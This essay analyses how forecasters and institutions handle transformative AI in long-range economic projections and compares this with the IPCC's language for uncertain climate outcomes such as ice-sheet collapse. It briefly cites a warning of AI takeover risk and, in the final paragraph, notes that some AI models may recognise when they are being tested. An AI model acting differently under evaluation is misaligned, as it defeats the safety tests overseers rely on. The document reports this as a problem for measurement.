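An average forecast of 3.9 times today's income is far too high if AI changes little, and about half of what people would earn if AI transforms the economy. A pension fund that planned for it would be wrong in either case, but it might suit an investor who spreads money over many projects and cares only about the average.

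The analyst also has to average incomes rather than growth rates, because a high growth rate compounds to much more than a low one. The average growth rate here is 2.4%, which would multiply income by only 3.3.

Most institutions publish a central projection that works more like a median, the value with half the probability on either side. If 100 equally likely futures are lined up from poorest to richest and p = 0.3, the 30 with transformative AI are at the rich end. The median is among the other 70, and it would hardly move if those 30 were a thousand times richer. It falls among the transformed futures only when p exceeds one half.

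The table shows this for a case where growth within each future is also uncertain, by 0.3 percentage points either way, as in the Social Security trustees' variants.

| Probability of transformative AI | Mean income after 50 years (today = 1) | Median income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 6.8 |

So a forecaster could raise p from 0% to 40% over several years while the published median rose by less than a tenth. A further rise to 60% would then almost triple the median, and readers would think the forecaster had suddenly changed their mind. A 90% range would show the possibility of the event much earlier, because its upper end reaches the transformed futures as soon as p exceeds 5%. Publishing p and a separate forecast for each case would be clearer still.

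The wording of a probability can also affect how well people understand it. Patt and Dessai describe an experiment about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is 95% reliable. Asked about a single patient with a positive result, people often put the chance of disease at 95%. They could count the false alarms when the question was about 1,000 patients, and they usually reached the right answer, about 2%. Readers may therefore understand "In 30 of 100 futures like this one, AI transforms the economy" better than "p = 0.3".

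### The Chicago Fed survey

The most detailed attempt to collect such numbers is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The team paid participants to complete the survey, which took eight hours on average.

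Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

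The descriptions cover what AI is able to do, not how widely it is used. A skill counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to AGI, and goes beyond it in robotics, but the economy might take much longer to change.

Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. The public gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%, respectively. All groups, including people who work on AI, considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

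Respondents then forecast US growth both unconditionally, taking everything into account, and conditionally, assuming a given scenario comes true. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth over the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050. "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, if rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, if rapid |
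|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the other two scenarios, economists expected growth of 2.0% (slow) and 2.6% (moderate) by 2030. The mixture rule gives a rough check on whether these answers agree with each other:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5.

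This matches the economists' unconditional forecast, so they are cautious both because they think rapid progress is unlikely and because they think it would add only about one percentage point to growth. In their written explanations, they mention slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The unconditional figures are medians, however, so they would look much the same if respondents expected far faster growth in the rapid scenario. If growth in that scenario were 15.4%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, and the scenario had a 14% probability, mean growth would rise to 4.2% but the median would barely move. The conditional forecasts are a better guide to what economists think about transformative AI, though they are also less certain. For 2050, the typical economist's 80% range in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7%.

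Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variance in the economists' forecasts of 2030 growth. About four-fifths comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen. This contradicts Cunningham, who found that forecasters disagree mainly about AI. But Cunningham compared published forecasts whose assumptions ranged from almost no further progress to full automation, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three scenario descriptions. Even with the same description of the rapid scenario, two economists may imagine quite different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect is small.

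Some features of the survey may also have kept the forecasts low. Its website prominently displayed historical growth, which could have anchored respondents to the past. The survey ended before most of this year's results in mathematics. In a separate panel in February 2026, respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### When forecasters expect it

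The probability of transformative AI in a projection to 2075 depends on when it might arrive, and estimates of that vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, whose median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, an earlier forecast for a demanding form of AGI had a median of 2033, with a quarter of the probability before 2028 and a quarter after 2045.

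Some well-informed people have recently given much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In a debate later in November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, though his median date for full automation was 2040. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

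| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" by late 2029 |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | AI surpasses people at most tasks | 14% by 2030 |
| Metaculus | AGI, including robotics | Median 2033 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers (2024) | AI outperforms people at every task | Median 2047 |
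| AI researchers (2024) | Full automation of every occupation | Median 2116 |

These estimates concern different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. A takeover could happen without an economic boom, and AI could equal every expert while laws keep it out of hospitals and courts. To get p for transformative AI, a forecaster must multiply the probability that the technology arrives in time by the probability that it then transforms the world. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. If the chance of such AI by 2100 were 70%, explosive growth would be about 35% likely. A forecaster who accepted the 70% but gave explosive growth only a 10% chance of following would get 7%.

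### How accurate long-range forecasts are

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of Karger's co-authors, has done the best-known research on whether such numbers can be trusted. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Later tournaments showed that some people forecast much better than others, year after year. But most of the questions in those tournaments resolved within about a year, so the results are weak evidence of skill at forecasting events in 2075.

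Very few forecasts are old enough to test over decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes. Long-range forecasting is therefore not hopeless, but both subjects change slowly, and the forecasters knew from history roughly how often such changes happen, whereas transformative AI has no such history.

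Forecasters have underestimated progress in AI itself. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists for the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One unlikely event is weak evidence that a forecast was wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests. This is some reason to think that cautious forecasts put the arrival of transformative AI too late. The economists could still be right about adoption, since AI can do well on these tests without changing how a hospital works.

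A probability for a unique event is also hard to score. If transformative AI arrives in 2060, a forecaster who gave it 30% in 2026 and one who gave it 80% can both say they allowed for it. The only practical test is how well such forecasters do on many related questions that resolve sooner.

### Whether the forecasts fit together

People can check a forecast against the same person's other forecasts even when they can't check it against events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger tournament that the 2022 questions came from. The superforecasters in that tournament gave AGI about a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, but their temperature forecast for that year was close to what one would expect without AGI. Critics took this as a sign that the superforecasters had not thought through what AGI would do.

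Under the mixture rule, if AGI changed the temperature by d degrees on average, the expected temperature would change by 0.75 × d. If the expected temperature did not change, d must be close to zero. Believing this could be reasonable. AGI might arrive in 2090, too late to affect much of the century's emissions. Governments might fail to agree on using it to cool the planet. Or its effects might cancel out, since faster growth raises emissions while better technology lowers them.

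The width of the forecast is a better test. Suppose that warming without AGI would be 2.9°C, with a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9°C, as in ScenarioMIP's Medium scenario, and that AGI makes the world 0.8°C warmer in half of the futures where it arrives and 0.8°C cooler in the other half. The mean would stay at 2.9°C, but the range would grow from 1.7°C wide to about 2.8°C. A forecaster who expects AGI to have large effects in unknown directions should therefore keep the central number and widen the range. If forecasters change neither, they either expect AGI to have little effect on the climate or have forgotten about it.

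Temperature is a poor variable for this test because AI affects it only indirectly. Income is better, and Karger and colleagues built such a check into their 2026 survey. They asked for the probability of the rapid scenario, the range of growth within it and the range overall, then calculated what each person must believe about the other scenarios. For 11–21% of economists, depending on the question, no belief about the other scenarios was consistent with their answers, because their overall range was too narrow for the probability they gave to rapid progress. The proportion was lower among superforecasters. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves the team fitted to the answers, but official forecasters could easily run the same check on their own forecasts.

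### When the tail decides the answer

An expected value can also depend almost entirely on unlikely outcomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes growth of 30% a year for 50 years. That would multiply income by about 500,000, so expected income after 50 years would be about 5,000 times today's, even if growth was 1.7% a year in the other 99% of cases. If the boom lasted only 20 years before growth returned to 1.7%, expected income would be about 5.5 times today's. The result would depend more on the assumed length of an unlikely boom than on estimates of ordinary growth.

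The economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result about losses, known as the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). A dollar is worth more to a poorer person, so economists deciding how much to spend on protecting the future give extra weight to futures in which people have lost most of their income. Suppose a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time income halves. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, the worst cases add less and less to the expected value of a future dollar, and the total is finite. If each halving is a third as likely, each adds 4/3 as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Society should then apparently give up almost everything today to protect a little income in the future.

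Weitzman showed that this happens whenever the distribution has a fat enough tail, meaning that probability falls too slowly as losses grow. Limited data make such tails hard to avoid, because people who have seen few events cannot be sure how extreme the next one might be. AI seems an obvious candidate for such a tail, since there are no past cases and some researchers think it could kill everyone.

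William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as income approaches zero. People don't behave as if this were true, or they would spend almost everything on avoiding tiny risks of disaster. Robert Pindyck made a similar point in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). If an analyst limits how valuable a dollar can become, the result is finite, and a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Pindyck also noted that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on each.

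These replies remove the infinity, but the answer still depends on the limit. In the example where each halving is a third as likely, suppose the first has a probability of 1% and a dollar is worth 1 if nothing goes wrong. A future dollar is then worth 1.4 on average if income can halve at most five times, 3 if it can halve up to ten times, and about 39 if it can halve up to twenty times. Economic data cannot settle which limit is right, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to value a dollar.

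An institution could therefore agree on p and still have an expected value that depends on a guess about the worst cases. Smith and Stern (2011) point out that governments can still manage such a risk by looking for policies that make the most dangerous outcomes less likely, even when the exact probabilities are uncertain.

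## How the IPCC reports outcomes it cannot give a probability

The IPCC has to assess some outcomes for which nobody has a defensible probability, such as the collapse of an ice sheet this century. It usually gives a range for the processes it understands fairly well, then describes the worse outcome separately, without a probability, and states how weak the evidence is. This requires one scale for probability and another for confidence in a finding.

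### Evidence, confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, which IPCC authors used again for the sixth report. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the level of agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. For example, ten studies that all rely on one ice-sheet model may count for less than three studies, one using satellites, one a different model and one ancient shorelines.

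If the authors know enough, they combine their ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with more evidence and more agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same ratings.

Confidence is different from probability. Suppose the only available model gives a 90% chance that a glacier will retreat by 2100, but the model leaves out the warm water underneath. IPCC authors might have low confidence in the 90%. This would mean that better knowledge could easily change the figure, not that they expect the glacier to stay where it is.

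Likelihood is the scale for probability. It has seven standard terms, and authors may add three more where they help.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (additional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (additional) | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
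| Extremely unlikely (additional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is likely, very likely and extremely likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability. The term is appropriate for a fair coin coming up heads. But if nobody has measured the rock under a glacier, the authors should report limited evidence instead of choosing a probability near 50%.

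### When authors may use each scale

How much the authors know determines which scale they may use.

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known, or nobody can measure the quantity | Evidence and agreement only, without a level of confidence |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
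| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or a range | A likelihood, which should rest on high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution itself or several percentiles, again with high or very high confidence |

Volcanoes are a good example of an event that qualifies for a likelihood. In the summary of the IPCC's 2021 report on climate science, Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, call it likely that at least one large explosive eruption will occur this century. Nobody can predict individual eruptions, but records covering 2,500 years show about two of this size per century. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a century is

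1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%,

which fits "likely". There is no such record for the collapse of an ice sheet under rapid man-made warming.

Authors should also judge a cause and its effects separately. The 2021 summary does this for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Allan and colleagues have medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. They don't give a probability for a collapse, but they say that one would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather, including a drier Europe.

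Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to present low-confidence and very-low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why they are presenting them. Without this rule, a report could contain too much speculation. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding a system, and that groups become overconfident once they agree. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it.

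### How the system grew

The first IPCC reports had no common rules for describing uncertainty, and in 1990 only Working Group I, which covers physical climate science, used uncertainty language. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance for several working groups in 2000, in time for the third report. Schneider was also arguing at the time for assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. The guidance defined confidence levels as probabilities, so "very low confidence" meant 0 to 5% and "medium" meant 33 to 67%. This made it hard to express doubt about a probability itself.

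For the fourth report, the IPCC (2005) issued new notes on uncertainty. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in the same book as *Scenarios*, says each of the three working groups could still choose the approach that suited its subject. After errors in the fourth report caused a scandal, the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010. Working Group III, which covers ways to cut emissions, already rated evidence and agreement, and the council recommended that all the groups do so. The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues followed the same year and separated confidence from probability.

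According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the IPCC's fifth report contained far more low-confidence statements than the fourth because its authors thought decision-makers needed them. The sixth report was the first to include deep uncertainty in its glossary.

### Three decades of wording about Antarctic ice

Sea level is the clearest case of this change. Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge slow its flow into the sea. If a shelf disappears, the glacier behind it can speed up. Where the rock slopes down towards the interior, the glacier's edge gets thicker as it retreats and loses ice faster, so the retreat can sustain itself. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. A more disputed process is marine ice cliff instability, in which the loss of a shelf leaves an ice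 cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight and exposes another cliff behind it.

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how IPCC reports since 1990 have described rapid ice loss.

| IPCC report | Rapid loss of Antarctic ice this century |
|---|---|
| 1990 | "Unlikely" |
| 1995 | Likelihood "low", though lack of knowledge makes the risk hard to quantify |
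| 2001 | "Very unlikely", with no allowance for it in the projections |
| 2007 | Authors cannot assess the likelihood |
| 2013 | Could add up to several tenths of a metre (medium confidence) |
| 2019 | Could push sea level above the likely range (low confidence) |
| 2021 | Could help add more than a metre under high emissions, as a storyline |

The IPCC at first treated an outcome it didn't understand as improbable. In 1995 it wrote in consecutive sentences that it didn't understand the outcome and that the outcome was improbable. New observations then surprised glaciologists, and existing models could not explain them.

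The 2007 report therefore gave no likely range for sea level. Its table of model results excluded rapid changes in ice flow, as the heading stated. The report separately estimated that faster ice flow might add up to 0.17 metres, but left this out of the totals. Some scientists praised this approach as courageous, while others complained that a range with some ice processes and not others would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues think that some planners may have used the partial range as if it were complete, but others took the warning seriously. British researchers, for example, used it in 2009 to help build a separate high-end scenario.

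In 2013, the IPCC again gave a likely range and put a caveat about Antarctica in the text and under the tables. Planners mostly overlooked the caveat. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason.

### Two ranges in one table

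The 2021 report put the uncertain numbers where readers would see them. It began with four probability distributions for sea-level rise, each based on a different way of estimating ice loss. Two came from large comparisons of ice-sheet models and had medium confidence. The third came from a single model that allows ice cliffs to collapse, and the fourth from a formal survey of experts. Any range that included these last two had low confidence, because there was little evidence and little agreement about the processes behind them.

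The authors used a probability box, or p-box, to combine distributions without deciding which is best. Suppose one method puts the middle 66% of its results between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, and another puts them between 0.6 and 1.0 metres. The box runs from the lowest value in either range to the highest, 0.5 to 1.0 metres. Each method gives at least a 66% chance of a result within the box, so the authors can call that range likely. Adding a disputed third method that gives 0.6 to 1.6 metres widens the box to 0.5–1.6 metres, which shows how much the methods' results differ.

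The table shows Allan and colleagues' results from the summary, relative to the average sea level of 1995–2014. They have medium confidence in all rows except the last.

| Emissions | Rise by 2100 (metres) | Rise by 2150 (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (SSP1-1.9) | 0.28–0.55 | 0.37–0.86 |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.32–0.62 | 0.46–0.99 |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 0.44–0.76 | 0.66–1.33 |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 |
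| Very high, with poorly understood ice-sheet processes | Approaching 2 | Approaching 5 |

Allan and colleagues give no likelihood for the rise in the last row. They write only that it "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". On the main chart of sea level, they draw it as a dashed line and state that it isn't part of a likely range. The IPCC repeated the dashed line in its 2023 synthesis report. The line follows the 83rd percentile of the most pessimistic method, so under that method there is still about a one-in-six chance that the sea will rise higher than the line.

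In a box in the full report, the IPCC uses a storyline to explain how the sea could rise so far. In it, the world warms strongly, and Antarctic ice shelves break up earlier than models project. Both kinds of instability then start abruptly around much of the continent. Greenland also melts and sheds ice faster than expected. Together, these changes could add more than a metre of sea level rise by 2100. Planners can use the storyline to ask which steps have begun, which they couldn't do with the 2-metre figure alone.

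The disagreement grows with time. For 2300 under very high emissions, Kopp and colleagues report a sea-level rise of 9.5–16.2 metres from the model with collapsing ice cliffs and 1.7–6.3 metres from the other methods. An average might be about 8 metres, which lies outside both ranges, and this is a good reason to report the estimates separately.

In simulations of the Thwaites Glacier published in 2024, ice cliffs did not collapse in this way before 2100, though the glacier will probably retreat unstably in the coming centuries. Results from one glacier don't settle the question for all of Antarctica, but they make the fastest version of the storyline somewhat less credible.

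### A figure tied to an implausible scenario

The figure of almost 2 metres assumes the emissions of SSP5-8.5, which climate modellers have since judged implausible. Kopp and colleagues already gave those emissions a low probability in 2023.

It would still be a mistake to discard the figure. Ice responds to temperature, whichever scenario produced it, and emissions might warm the climate more than expected. The 5–95% range for the new High scenario reaches 4.4°C in 2100, roughly the IPCC's 2021 central estimate for SSP5-8.5. But a planner can't simply apply the figure to a world with lower emissions. The IPCC had enough research to make low-confidence projections for only two scenarios, low and very high, and the instabilities seem to add relatively little in the low one. Current policies lead to emissions between the two, and Kopp and colleagues say nobody can yet tell, even with low confidence,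 at what level of emissions the instabilities would become important.

In 2017, a US government task force set its highest scenario for sea-level rise by 2100 at 2.5 metres. In 2022, it lowered this to 2.0 metres because of the separate high-end figure in the IPCC's assessment. The new scenario is still far above the IPCC's likely range.

### When the sea will reach a given level

The IPCC's 2021 report also includes a new chart showing when sea level rise would pass levels between 0.5 and 2 metres under each scenario. Most charts show how high the sea might be in a certain year, but some users would rather know when it will reach a certain height, because that is what determines when a flood barrier fails. The chart includes the low-confidence projections in lighter shading.

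A city might have a barrier that copes with up to 1 metre of sea-level rise. Under very high emissions, the top of the likely range reaches 1 metre around 2100 and the bottom reaches it just after 2150, so the city will probably need a new barrier between those dates. In the ice-sheet storyline, it needs one well before 2100. Under low emissions, even the top of the likely range is still just below 1 metre in 2150.

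For small rises, this display shows that the main uncertainty is timing. It also suits plans that change as the sea rises. It is less helpful for a level the sea may never reach, since "after 2150" and "never" look much the same on a chart that stops in 2150.

### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

The storyline belongs to a wider category, low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which the IPCC introduced in its sixth report. Allan and colleagues define these as outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known" but whose effects on society and ecosystems could be high. The definition therefore covers both outcomes known to be unlikely and outcomes whose probability is poorly known.

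Climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2, has extreme values that the IPCC can say are improbable. The IPCC's *Illustrating concepts of low-likelihood outcomes*, a figure in the 2021 report, gives a likely range of 2.5–4.0°C and a very likely range of 2.0–5.0°C. Values outside the wider range have a combined probability of at most 10%, so the IPCC can describe a sensitivity above 5°C as a low-likelihood outcome. The probability that ice cliffs will collapse, however, is "not well known" and might be tiny or substantial.

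The IPCC can report that a probability is rising without knowing its value. Allan and colleagues have high confidence that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes become more probable as the world warms. A government can use this when it decides how fast to cut emissions, even if it doesn't know whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%. The 2021 summary also states that ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming far above the very likely range "are part of risk assessment", so an assessment should include such outcomes even when they are improbable or their probability is unknown.

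The IPCC had an older category for some of these events. Since 2001, it has grouped climate risks under five "reasons for concern":

- risks to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs;
- extreme weather;
- the uneven distribution of impacts;
- total impacts across the world;
- large-scale singular events.

Large-scale singular events are large, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes in a system, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet. Some are also low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, but a singular event need not be improbable, especially in a very warm world.

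The IPCC displays the five reasons for concern in "burning embers" diagrams. Each reason has a vertical bar that darkens as global temperature rises and the risk grows. The colours blend into each other, and the IPCC states its confidence in where each transition lies. The diagrams show how much warming makes the risk moderate, high or very high, so the IPCC does not have to give a date or an exact probability for a collapse. It uses emissions scenarios to estimate when the world will reach those temperatures.

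### The Paris workshop of November 2025

The phrase "low-likelihood" soon proved problematic. From 26 to 28 November 2025, the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, held a workshop in Paris on high-impact events and tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The participants reviewed four official definitions and recommended changing all of them, according to the proceedings in the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group I* (2026).

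They agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests to readers that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low. They proposed "High Impact Potential" instead, for events "whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severely consequential". They also considered "possible" and "plausible", and wanted a word that would not imply any probability. They did not settle how large an area an event must affect to qualify.

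This would change which outcomes the category includes, as well as its name. The existing category includes outcomes with a known low probability, while the new definition covers only outcomes whose probability is poorly known. A climate sensitivity above 5°C would seem to fall outside the new definition. The change would remove the confusion, but the IPCC would need another name for improbable outcomes that its authors understand fairly well.

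The participants also recommended using more storylines and comparing worlds with and without particular tipping points. For instance, authors could show Europe's climate if the Atlantic circulation collapsed, or draw two versions of the burning embers diagram. The participants suggested putting these "what-if" results in the IPCC's online atlas.

The workshop's recommendations are only advice, since the IPCC did not review the proceedings, which carry a disclaimer that they do not reflect its policy or views. The seventh report will have a chapter on such events, but the chapter's title, as the proceedings give it, still includes the phrase "low-likelihood high impact events". The workshop's chairs reported a "fervent uptake" of its results at the report authors' first meeting a week later, but did not say whether this included the new term. The authors completed a first rough draft in February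 2026 and planned to meet again in April. When the working group reported to governments in March, "High Impact Potential" was still a recommendation.

### How readers understand the terms

Readers often misunderstand even the terms that the IPCC defines with exact percentages. In an experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, published in 2009, people who read sentences from an IPCC report placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They did better when the percentages appeared next to the terms. The 2021 summary still gives the percentages in a footnote. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the outcome is.

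Specialists also misread the IPCC's likelihood terms. In its 2013 sea-level projections, the IPCC took the range that contained 90% of the model results but called it only "likely", because the models might share the same faults. This meant there was roughly a one-third chance of a result outside the range. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments and found that none interpreted the range correctly and four treated it as a 90% range. Planners using that interpretation would have put the chance of exceeding the top of the range at about 5%, when the IPCC meant about 17%.

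In response, the IPCC defined the likely range for sea level in its later reports as the 17th to 83rd percentile. It is unclear whether the 2021 format as a whole works better. Kopp and colleagues, who have all worked with the IPCC, call this an empirical question for social scientists. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Scientists preparing Maryland's projections put both higher- and lower-confidence numbers in tables in an early draft, then moved the lower-confidence ones into the text because they feared that readers would miss the difference. This avoids presenting the two sets of numbers as equally certain, but readers missed the IPCC's 2013 caveat because it was also in the text.

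Marie Juanchich and colleagues reported in 2025 that people see less scientific agreement behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one with "a small probability", even if the numerical chance is the same. "Unlikely" also draws attention to the possibility that the outcome won't happen, which could discourage people from preparing. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating the chances both ways, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, but this requires a number. For outcomes without one, the IPCC wrote "cannot be ruled out" in 2021, which could describe a chance of one in a million or one in three.

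In a 2020 paper, several past and present IPCC authors argued that sea level is far more likely to end up above the projected range than below it, and that the IPCC's terminology could conceal this. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative summarises the paper in a note, *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*. The dashed line of 2021 addresses much of this criticism because it extends only upwards, but readers who use only the likely range will still miss it.

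### Uneven use and political pressure

The three working groups use the scales differently. In the fifth report, likelihoods were most common in Working Group I, confidence levels in Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, and ratings of evidence and agreement in Working Group III. The difference partly reflects the evidence available, so it doesn't by itself show that climate physics is more certain than climate policy. A physicist can run a model hundreds of times, while someone who studies carbon taxes may have only a few countries to compare. In the sixth report, all three groups used confidence levels where they couldn't give probabilities, which made comparison easier.

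Working Group I has also departed from the guidance, under which a likelihood should rest on high or very high confidence. Its likely ranges for sea level have only medium confidence. The authors stated this next to the numbers, and the guidance does allow a likelihood for a range "when possible". Reporting the range this way seems better than withholding it, as the authors did in 2007, but it means that "likely" may rest on weaker evidence in one part of a report than in another.

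*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* finds that confidence levels often depend on expert judgement instead of a transparent process that others could repeat. It recommends basing them on systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question by fixed rules. This could work well for carbon taxes, where researchers can measure what past policies did. It would help less with the collapse of an ice sheet, where there would be few studies to review and no modern example.

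*Uncertainty* also objects that the IPCC's language excludes useful knowledge. The IPCC wants key findings to carry a confidence level or likelihood where possible, so research that doesn't fit those scales, such as a close study of one community, tends not to become a key finding. The guidance leaves some room for such research, because authors can report evidence and agreement alone. They can also state findings as facts when the evidence is overwhelming.

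Governments also have an interest in the wording, since they approve each summary line by line. At the 2021 meeting, Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" was not calibrated language. *Uncertainty* describes such demands as a way to slow the proceedings and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. Germany's delegation wanted stronger wording and asked why a "virtually certain" finding was not simply a fact. The authors kept the word "unequivocal", but the sentence now refers to the "atmosphere, ocean and land" instead of the whole climate system. They could defend the word because the evidence was overwhelming. A warning about an outcome without a probability is harder to defend, so Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to include a "traceable account" in the full report, explaining how they got from the evidence to each statement.

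## Whether the IPCC's way of reporting suits transformative AI

A budget office could treat AI as the IPCC treats the collapse of ice sheets, by describing a transformed economy separately from its main range of forecasts. Much of the IPCC's practice would carry over. But AI forecasters mostly can't separate their subject from human decisions the way the IPCC can separate out the physics of ice.

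### From ice sheets to AI

To write a storyline, authors need to know roughly how the outcome would happen. The IPCC can describe step by step how an ice sheet would collapse, and an office could do the same for explosive growth, from machines that replace workers to machines that improve AI.

The steps for AI are less well understood. Physical laws put fairly firm limits on how fast ice can flow, while economists' limits on growth depend on what they assume machines can do. Researchers know least about how far AI will speed up AI research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find "minimal empirical understanding" of this feedback in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They cite a test in which AI agents beat people at two-hour research engineering tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour tasks. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific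 Panel on AI* (2026) treats these results as a lower bound because AI has improved since.

AI is also harder to observe than the climate. Anyone with satellite data can measure a glacier, and measuring it doesn't change how it behaves. According to the United Nations panel, AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that the companies choose to share. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested. This makes it hard to get the independent lines of evidence on which the IPCC's ratings depend.

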